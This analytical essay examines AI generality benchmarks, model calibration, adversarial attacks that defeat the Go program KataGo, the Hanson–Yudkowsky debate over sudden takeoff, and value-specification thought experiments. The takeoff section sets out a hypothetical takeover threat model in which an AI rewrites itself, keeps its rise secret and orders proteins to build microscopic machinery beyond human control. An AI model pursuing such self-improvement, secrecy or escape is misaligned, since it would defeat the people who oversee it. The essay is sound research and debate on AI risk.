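The two setups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the setup's role in the high score, because preserving a model's reasoning doesn't tell it how to play, and human players also remember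 what they were just thinking. But the 37-point gap between the setups in September was a real weakness. It suggests Astra was much better at working out a game than at choosing what to write down about it.

GPT-6 Astra also did better with more time to think, scoring 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard setup. Maximum effort cost less overall (about $26,000 against $48,000) because the model needed fewer moves. On 96% of the levels, Astra took fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested.

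These results extend beyond one company's largest model. ARC Prize also runs a contest for programs with no internet access and limited hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was 91.25% a year later.

So present models can cope with a large class of problems that their designers never saw. But the puzzles are still rather tidy, with fixed rules and a clear way to tell whether the player has won, and companies have had a strong incentive to train their models on similar ones. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model would do in a messy office or a hospital ward.

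### Uneven ability

In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. It also scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people with no mathematical training can play. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score "scandalous".

OpenAI was also puzzled. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the test again with two settings that let the model keep its reasoning and condense its history. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Much of the unevenness therefore came from the test conditions, though even the tripled score was far below what people manage.

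This pattern persists. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, wrote in November that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. That combination would be odd in a person. His assessment of the model is only one reviewer's judgment, based partly on other users' reports.

### Do models know what they don't know?

Like MYCIN with cholera, language models can be wrong without showing any sign of it, and lawyers were among the first people this harmed. Haigh recounts how Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side objected, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it invented those too.

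One way researchers test for this is by measuring calibration. When a well-calibrated model says it is 80% certain, it is right about 80% of the time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan and colleagues, tested the leading models of the time on very hard questions from experts and had them state their confidence in each answer. The models got fewer than one in ten right, and their stated confidence was typically more than 70 percentage points too high.

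The other way is to count how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argued that the usual scoring teaches models to guess. Suppose a model is 20% sure of an answer. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing averages −0.6, so the model should decline.

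In an example OpenAI published alongside that paper, its older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions on a factual test correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. A newer model, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, but almost anyone would prefer to rely on the newer one.

The testing company Artificial Analysis built a test in late 2025 that does subtract points for wrong answers, and only three of the models it first tried scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released soon afterwards, got a record 53% of the questions right, but when it didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on a later version, but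 Gemini's result shows that an accurate model may still rarely admit when it doesn't know an answer.

These figures are about a year old, and the newest models may well do better. Models can already decline plainly to answer when they don't know something, and training can make them do so more often. The harder problem is that fluent mistakes look like fluent correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

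### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a program that trained by playing Go against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for a weakness in KataGo by training a second program, the attacker, against it. They froze KataGo so that it couldn't adapt, and let the attacker use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. They had the attacker play many games and rewarded it for winning.

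The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo usually rated its chance of winning at around 99% until shortly before it lost the whole ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

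This fits both parts of McCarthy's definition, even though nobody had written KataGo's rules of play by hand. Self-play had made KataGo excellent in the positions reached by good players, who rarely build such rings.

Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training. A new attacker won 91% of its games.
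- The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained a new attacker, and so on for nine rounds. The next attacker won 81%.
- They replaced the network with a vision transformer, a different design that can compare distant parts of the board directly. An attacker won 78%.

The defences helped against the old attacks, but a newly trained attacker beat each one, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The last result is the most informative because it suggests that the design of KataGo's original network was not the only cause. That network processes the board in small patches, which could make it lose count of the stones around a loop, but the new design should have fixed the problem if that were the whole explanation.

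KataGo is narrow, so this doesn't show that large language models have equally serious weaknesses. But Go should be an easy case, because it has perfect information and simple rules and allows unlimited practice. KataGo was still unreliable against opponents looking for its weaknesses, even though it was superhuman on average.

### Marcus, Chollet and Ruthenis on generality

Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author on Cyc, has argued for years that neural networks need explicit symbols. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and tracked the pieces in its own shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He thought the model was impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected it to work best where answers are easy to verify and to have plenty of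 trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

The point about robustness is fair, and the Go results support it. Marcus was only partly right about symbols. They are useful for this kind of problem, as he said, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the model learned to use them in training.

Chollet thinks most tests measure skill at a task, which a system can gain from enough examples without being intelligent. He judges intelligence by how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which he co-wrote, said that leading models could still reason only in areas their training knowledge covered. A month earlier, ARC Prize (2025) had written that AGI would need new ideas.

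Astra, a later model, learned the games in fewer moves than most people, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet asked for. He could reply that counting moves leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice that went into the model beforehand. But people also draw on evolution and childhood, and it is hard to say how much of that to count. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and the games test only one sort of skill.

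In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that generality has no degrees, and that a mind either can model any system it meets or can't. He compares generality to Turing-completeness in computers. A Turing-complete machine can run any program, given enough time and memory, but a machine that just misses Turing-completeness can't.

Ruthenis argued that language models lacked general intelligence. Suppose a prompt states that vulpnftj = −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. A model answers 2, though it has surely never seen that variable. Ruthenis's explanation was that the model already has a slot for "name of a variable" and fills it in. He argued that everything a language model does works this way, with slots at higher and higher levels up to "do mathematics", and that the model has a vast stock of ready-made methods but cannot make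 new ones. As evidence, he noted that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs.

That evidence no longer holds, since models have now settled open problems in mathematics. Ruthenis could reply that those proofs also recombine known methods, but most human proofs do too. He had also admitted that it is very hard to tell from the outside whether a system has crossed the line. A commenter on his essay asked what the world would look like if there were no such line, or if it were so low that simple networks had crossed it decades ago. The comparison with computers somewhat favours the second possibility, because even some very simple machines are Turing-complete.

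The ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose in steps rather than all at once. In the standard setup, they went from under 1% to 7.8%, then 62.7%, then 70.3% in eight months, which is extremely fast. This counts against Ruthenis but doesn't settle the matter, because a hidden switch inside the network could still produce a gradual rise in scores.

### Was the first belief wrong?

The first belief was that hand-coded programs stay narrow, and no hand-coded program has become general. Language models are not counterexamples, because their abilities come from data. People write the code that trains them, but that code contains no facts about Peru, cholera or French.

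The best recent attempt to do without neural networks is a program called AlexNot. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of about $0.000035 each. That is far more than most people would have expected of a purely symbolic program, and would have placed it among the top few contest entries in 2025 if its score held up on the private puzzles. But AlexNot searches for a short program that fits the examples, rather than relying on a hand-written rule for every puzzle. This search is itself a kind of learning, and AlexNot's makers don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

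Narrow programs have also returned, but now trained systems write them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 using an open language model. For each puzzle, several copies of the model write small programs and test them on the examples, and another copy checks and revises the results. Each program may be as narrow as MYCIN and useless on the next puzzle, but that doesn't matter much because the model can write another in minutes.

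Lanier and others drew a stronger claim from this belief, that software in general must break when it meets something new, and that claim turned out to be wrong. Trained systems break less often, but in more surprising situations. A programmer could read MYCIN's rules and see that none of them mentioned fluid loss, while KataGo's developers learned about the rings only when somebody trained a program to find them.

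## Did the argument for a sudden takeoff by one project depend on hand-built AI?

The trained systems that became general needed enormous amounts of text and computing power, and large companies built them. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a small team to build general AI first. The team would work out how intelligence operates, write a fairly compact program, and switch it on. The program could then improve its own code until, perhaps within weeks, it was more powerful than the rest of the world combined. People call this takeoff "foom".

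Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years in AI research, thought a sudden takeoff by one project very unlikely, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it for weeks on a blog they shared. Much of Yudkowsky's case depended on hand-built AI, including nearly all his reasons for expecting the project to be small and cheap. But his feedback argument, that machines good at AI research will speed up AI research, doesn't depend on how the AI is built.

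### The brain in a box

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts, the transcript of a live debate from 2011 and some later writing. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and both wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single "hand-coded" AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10% (p. 507).

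Yudkowsky called his picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed (p. 436). The version he feared most goes roughly like this (pp. 235, 273–274):

1. Programmers who only partly understand intelligence write a mind that is duller than they are but much faster.
2. The mind improves its own code, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next.
3. It reaches the level of a very clever person, works out the theory of AI for itself, and speeds up sharply.
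4. It orders custom proteins from a laboratory over the internet, uses them to build microscopic machinery, and no longer needs anybody's help.

Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, though he later said that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years (p. 403). Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that people have kept secrets for two years before (p. 408).

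### Ten insights and an old desktop

One small team could manage this only if little was left to discover. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that "about ten more insights" were missing, each about as important as Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes (p. 445). He based this on the impression he had formed of what was and wasn't known after looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science, and he admitted that it was hard to argue from data. A few minutes later he said one or two insights might be enough to put a machine far ahead (p. 450).

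Yudkowsky didn't think the team would need much hardware either. He suspected that somebody could build a mind roughly as capable as a person's on an ordinary desktop computer of 2008, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (p. 257). He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. He reasoned that evolution had designed the brain badly. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while a processor of the time ran two billion cycles, so he thought much of the brain's huge parallel machinery made up for its slowness (p. 266).

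Yudkowsky's main evidence was a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and they have nearly all the same parts as chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees do no science. This suggested to him that a modest change in design had made an enormous difference, and he saw no reason why the next such change should make a smaller one.

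Hanson explained the same facts by culture. Language let people pass on what they learned, so knowledge accumulated, and a species that shares slightly too little gets hardly any of this benefit (p. 495). Both explanations fit the facts, and a single case gives little basis for choosing between them.

Finally, Yudkowsky had to explain why competitors wouldn't keep up. He argued that AI programs can't easily trade what they know. Even if two identical programs see the same apple, each forms its own concept of it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language" (p. 278). The projects he had seen at AGI conferences had hardly anything in common. If that remained true, any improvement an AI made to itself would not spread to other projects (p. 281).

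### Hanson's thousands of small improvements

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to make better tools, keeps them secret, and then suddenly comes to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s planned to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and then "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users (p. 10).

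He divided a mind into architecture, its most basic and least replaceable features, and content, the many small pieces that fill it. If a project found twenty deep insights into architecture and each one doubled its power, the total gain would be a factor of about a million, which he thought was "nowhere near enough" to overtake the world (p. 355). Yudkowsky replied that the programmers would make the early improvements themselves over some years, and that a further gain of somewhere between a hundredfold and a millionfold would then be enough for the AI to develop microscopic machinery (p. 400).

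Hanson also expected the variety of designs to disappear. New technologies start out in many incompatible forms, then settle on one that everybody uses, as cars did. After that, companies can share parts and improve on one another's work, and those who start from scratch on their own rarely win (pp. 339–341). The whole AI industry might then grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead of the others.

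Hanson and Yudkowsky held their live debate at the trading firm Jane Street. Beforehand, 45 members of the audience agreed with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 agreed with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, so the debate mainly made people less sure.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The argument about feedback is easier to see with a toy equation. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it:

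> dI/dt = c × I^k

- I is the intelligence available for AI research, with today's level set at 1.
- dI/dt is how fast I is growing.
- c sets the pace at the start. Here it is 0.5 a year, so I begins by growing at a rate of 50% a year.
- k says how well the investment pays. If k is 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the speed of progress. If k is 0.5, doubling it makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because the remaining problems are harder. If k is 1.5, progress becomes about 2.8 times as fast.

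With these numbers, the solutions are I = (1 + t/4)² for k = 0.5, I = e^(t/2) for k = 1, and I = 1/(1 − t/4)² for k = 1.5, where t is time in years.

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | no value after year 4 |

After one year the three cases look almost the same. By the fourth year, one has grown slowly to about 4 and another is approaching infinity. Real growth would hit a limit first, such as a shortage of chips, but it could still be very sudden.

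Yudkowsky used a similar equation in 2008 to show why feedback matters, although he didn't think anyone could solve such equations to forecast a real AI (pp. 245–246). Science had grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same. If the brains doing the science could improve too, he expected progress either to die out or to explode. He thought a gentle takeoff would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns" (p. 249). Hanson was unpersuaded, because anyone can get infinite growth on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything that slows them down. In real economies dozens of such loops run at once, and the total has usually been plain exponential growth (pp. 354–355).

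Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, and below one, the reaction fizzles. In Fermi's reactor the figure was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons come out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky described three corresponding futures: a fizzle, in which smarter machines hardly help; a "combustion", in which the world economy speeds up but people have some time to react; and an explosion. He left the question of which to expect as an open problem.

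The late neutrons are the most useful part of the comparison because the speed of a takeoff depends on how long each round of improvement takes, as well as on the return from it. A seed AI that edits its own code can finish a round in minutes. A trained network has no such code to edit, since its abilities are in billions of numbers that nobody can improve simply by rewriting them. It can help people design its successor, but training that successor takes weeks or months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

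The short rounds, the handful of insights, the old desktop and the barriers between projects all came from the picture of a designed mind, because Yudkowsky was imagining a program that somebody understood well enough to write compactly and in a style of its own. The equation doesn't depend on any of this, since it is the same whether I stands for one program in a basement or for a whole industry.

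### Scoring the debate

1a3orn (2023), in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, went through the book looking for predictions that could already be checked. 1a3orn judged that Hanson had probably done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
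| Does progress need vast computing power? | No, mainly better algorithms | Yes, along with a lot of content | Hanson |
| Can AI projects share what they learn? | Only with difficulty | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Much less than people think | Yes | Too unclear to call |
| Do simple designs become broadly capable? | Later said he had predicted it | Doubtful | Depends on the reading |

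Hanson admired the size of Cyc, Lenat's hand-typed store of common sense, and expected serious AI projects to import it (p. 227). Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if a million programmers were working on it (p. 229). No leading AI system uses Cyc, so Yudkowsky was clearly right on this point, although his complaint about meaningless tokens would have ruled out language models too.

Yudkowsky's worst miss was about computing power. In 2008 he made fun of several plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to raise venture capital, buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain, and run the best available neural networks on it (p. 346). OpenAI later did something fairly close to this, though Yudkowsky had added that such plans might not be wrong. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI mostly succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously"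 (p. 497), which describes the next decade very well.

The desktop from 1996 could perform perhaps 300 million operations a second, so training GPT-3 on it would have taken about 30 million years. Yudkowsky could reply that a well-designed mind would need far less computation, and nobody has proved that this is impossible in principle. 1a3orn quotes him saying, in a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that the huge spending reflects the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" and not a basic fact about computer science.

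Some commenters on the review defended him. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with a copy of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer than with a shipment of modern chips. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a decent language model, so thinking takes little computing once the model has been trained. The reviewer replied that the laptop models were much worse than the big ones, and that learning is a large part of intelligence. A third commenter remembered estimates that algorithms were improving faster than hardware budgets were growing. Figures that Epoch AI published in 2024 suggest the opposite. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance was falling to about a third each year, while companies were increasing the amount they used four- or fivefold.

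Hanson was right that designs would converge. By 2023 nearly everyone used neural networks, mostly transformers, so an improvement to the transformer could help with speech, images and text. 1a3orn also thought that knowledge had turned out to be easy to share between trained systems. Developers feed one network's output into another, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights.

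Several commenters would have sided with Yudkowsky on this point. Averaging networks' weights generally works only if the networks started as copies of the same trained model, and companies mostly train each new model from scratch, which would be surprising if knowledge were easy to pass on. That is a good objection to sharing by direct transfer, but training one network on text written by another is a cruder method that works even when the two are quite different. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it used its reasoning model's answers to train smaller models from two other companies. Yudkowsky had thought AIs would need a special language for exchanging knowledge, but ordinary written language turned out to work quite well.

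In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. After three days it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side. He argued that people had spent centuries building up knowledge of Go, that Hanson saw the need for such knowledge as the main obstacle to a rapid rise, and that the program had played better without it. Hanson answered that the result was only a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much knowledge of this kind.

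Hanson's answer seems right. A program can practise Go millions of times at no risk, and the rules determine exactly who has won. 1a3orn noted that DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II had to start from records of human games. (1a3orn said the same of OpenAI's program for Dota 2, but it started from random settings and learned by playing against itself, with some help from rewards people designed.) Language models are much stronger evidence for Hanson, since they learn from a large fraction of everything people have written.

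Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had quite this in mind. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design (p. 341). He thought an AI would have to inherit a great deal of human knowledge, and he was right, but much of that knowledge arrived as raw text. Yudkowsky did expect an AI to absorb the internet very quickly, but only after a few brilliant ideas had made it clever enough to understand what it read (pp. 453–454), whereas language models became clever by training on text.

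Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3 supported his side of the debate with Hanson about how broad one mind's abilities can be. In the discussion with Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a special part of the brain for it, so one mind can cover many fields. GPT-3 had a simpler design than Yudkowsky had imagined and turned out broader than he had predicted, so he thought reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own position was.

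1a3orn searched the book for the argument about cars and couldn't find it, but the book does contain a similar one. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that did biology research as people do would need a whole mind behind it, and could therefore learn many other jobs, just as no economy can make only toasters (p. 277). He was arguing against a world of many specialised AIs, which was how he summarised Hanson's view, though he said the summary might be unfair. One model now writes programs, drafts contracts and proves theorems, so Yudkowsky deserves credit for expecting breadth. But he didn't expect a simple design. In 2002 he had insisted on a mind with many specialised parts, and in 2008 he said he was "emphatically not" using neural networks (p. 344).

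The review's five questions cover the two men's general views of AI, not foom itself. Someone who was wrong about hardware could still be right about what happens when machines do the research.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave the best-known alternative in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something useful, somebody will build a slightly worse one. People will use it, so the world will already be changing fast when the better one arrives. A sudden jump would require that the slightly worse AI be nearly useless or that everyone overlook it.

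In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, while at recent growth rates of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than twenty years. He thought a slow takeoff would leave less time before AI transformed the world, because weaker systems would start having large effects earlier.

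So far, events have looked more like his account. GPT-3 was useful for a few things and its successors for more, and companies spent more on each generation because the previous one had been valuable. Yudkowsky described a similar scenario in 2008, in which researchers running an AI on huge amounts of hardware push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said that if it happened, it would "count as a hit against me to some degree" (p. 275).

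Yudkowsky has done better than Christiano on at least one forecast. In late 2021, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is weak evidence that progress is less smooth than Christiano expected, since both men had thought it would probably not happen.

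### AI that does AI research

By late 2026, AI development looked very different from a small project in a basement. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, published by The Next Web in October, reported that five American companies had promised that much in future spending. The figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some things unrelated to AI, so it isn't the cost of building a single AI system. But companies would not spend this much if a clever program on an old desktop were enough. Several companies also have models of similar ability, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind.

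Meanwhile, AI has begun to help improve AI. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. An early example of trained systems contributing to this work is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests them and keeps the best. It made one of the calculations used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini was one of the models proposing the changes, so it helped speed up the training of its own successor.

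A gain of 1% is not a sudden takeoff. Larger gains are limited by whatever the machines can't yet speed up. If AI did 80% of the work on a project instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, the project would go only five times as fast. In AI research, the slow part may well be experiments, since a thousand automated researchers would still have to share the same chips.

Some researchers have tried to estimate something close to the exponent in the toy equation. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, asked whether each doubling of research effort would more than double how much AI software gets out of the same hardware, once AI had fully automated the work on that software. If it does, progress speeds up even with no new chips. Their best guess was 1.2 doublings, just above the threshold of one, but their range ran from 0.4 to 3.6. Within that range,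 progress could either slow down or speed up, which is roughly where Yudkowsky had left the problem in 2013.

People inside the companies take the possibility seriously. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers work on trained networks in some of the most expensive projects in the world, so the letter shows that the worry about feedback has outlasted the idea of a seed AI, though it can't show that an explosion is coming.

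Feedback across a whole industry could be dangerous even if no single project pulled ahead. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even if AIs shared all their improvements with one another, people couldn't install those improvements in their own brains, so the AIs would together leave people behind (p. 282). Hanson replied that the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger these by robbing or killing people (p. 357). That depends on whether AIs could exclude people without threatening one another, not on the number of insights or the size of the computer.

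### Could a small project still do it?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks people have dismissed the idea of a sudden takeoff by one small project too soon. In "Foom & Doom 1", an essay from June 2025, he argued that language models are probably not the kind of AI that will far surpass people. He expects that kind of AI to come from a design nobody has found yet, one closer to the way the human brain learns.

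Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People invented language, science and industry without another species' writings to learn from, using a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Byrnes thinks much of this ability comes from a fairly simple learning method in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He guessed that once researchers had that method working well enough to be impressive, they might need no more than 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. The resulting AI would also run on modest hardware. In this version of the argument, the AI doesn't have to rewrite itself, because most of the jump in ability comes from finding the right method.

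The AI Byrnes describes would learn nearly everything it knows, so the argument for a takeoff by a small project doesn't strictly depend on a hand-built mind. The argument still needs Yudkowsky's other assumption, that a few ideas are missing and that they are powerful enough to make up for a lack of money and data.

There are good reasons to doubt this. People have been looking for a simple secret of intelligence since the 1950s, and so far simple methods have become general only with enormous amounts of data and computing power. Byrnes's argument also relied on the limits of language models, which have since solved open problems in mathematics. If the missing method exists, the large companies have the most researchers to look for it, now with help from AI, and they could quickly copy a rival's discovery once they knew what it was.

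Hanson did once describe how a small lead could become decisive, in the case of copying a human brain into a computer. Such a copy doesn't work at all until it is nearly right, and then it works as well as a person. If computing power were already cheap at that point, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at high speed (pp. 461–462). Hanson thought this fairly unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready. But if someone discovers Byrnes's method in the next few years, the data centres to run it on will already exist.

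## Why did early writers expect a machine to carry out wishes too literally?

If one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone's control, as Yudkowsky feared, much would depend on its goals. Its makers would presumably want it to do good, but the early writers on AI risk thought it might well do something terrible while following its instructions exactly. They saw this as a problem of value specification, which means stating which outcomes people want in a form a machine can use.

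Different writers supplied parts of the argument. The full argument has five premises, some of which rest on the old beliefs about general intelligence.

| Premise | Does it rest on an old belief? |
|---|---|
| 1. What people value is complicated. | No |
| 2. Somebody has to write the machine's goal in a form it can use. | Yes: a general mind is designed, with its goal written in |
| 3. The machine will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. | Partly: it assumes that the machine pursues exactly what somebody wrote |
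| 4. A machine will understand what people mean only when it is nearly as intelligent as they are. | Yes: language arrives late, together with everything else |
| 5. By then, the machine will resist any change to its goal. | No, but it matters much less if understanding comes early |

If all five are true, people have to get the goal right while the machine is still too simple to help them.

### The mother in the burning building

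*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless the user gets the outcome they want. The user sets the chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads brings a 99% chance of a reset and tails only 1%, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads.

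The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has a regret button and avoids any future in which the user presses that button. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach it.

If the user rules out explosions, the mother may fall from a window and break her neck. If the user asks for her to be alive, she may come out horribly burned. Yudkowsky also asked whether it would be all right if the family dog died fetching help, or if a convicted murderer died saving her. Each new clause deals with one bad way of getting her out, and people can't list every bad way because most would never occur to them. He compared this to his parody in which researchers program addition by typing in one sum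 after another.

A human rescuer doesn't need the list, because the rescuer already cares about the same things. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

According to the complexity of value argument, the shortest program that would reproduce all of a person's judgments about outcomes is finite but very long. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped to found, illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. It holds that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python, a common programming language. It also admits that nobody can settle the matter for certain without first settling what makes anything good.

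The complexity claim seems right, but the story makes the pump look worse than it need be. If, without the pump, the mother has a one in ten chance of being rescued by a firefighter and a one in a million chance of being thrown out by an explosion, the rescue is 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the user then sets the pump to favour the explosion's greater distance by 99 to 1, as with the coin, the rescue is still about a thousand times as likely. The pump blows up the building only if it is set to favour distance extremely strongly.

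In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the essay was about how much information a goal has to contain, and never about what an AI could understand. That fits the text, since the pump has no mind. For the same reason, the story can't show that a clever machine would misunderstand anyone.

### The broom and the cauldron

Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, used a different story in a 2017 talk at Google, which he wrote up in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares imagined that Mickey had programmed the broom. Under the program's goal, a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. The broom predicts how likely each possible action is to leave the cauldron full, and picks an action with a high expected score.

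This goal gives the broom no extra points for extra water, but the broom still has a reason to keep pouring, because it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the broom is 99.9% sure, its expected score is 0.999. If more water would make it 99.99% sure, pouring raises the expected score to 0.9999. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the goal counts against pouring more.

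Mickey cares about other things too. Soares suggested that on Mickey's scale a flooded workshop would count −10, a death −1,000,000, and a funny outcome +0.2, among many other things. The table leaves out the funny outcome and uses made-up probabilities.

| Plan | Chance cauldron is full | Chance of flood | Chance somebody dies | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
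| Ten more buckets | 99.99% | 50% | 0 | 0.9999 | −4.0 |
| Pour all night | 99.999% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.99999 | −109 |

The broom ranks the plans in the opposite order to Mickey.

An obvious fix is to subtract 0.001 from the broom's score for every bucket. Once the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, another bucket can't gain it more than the penalty, so it stops. But a clever enough broom could divert a stream through the window, which takes no buckets, and Mickey would have to add another rule. Mickey wants the broom not to try too hard, and Soares said that researchers were still working out how to state that formally.

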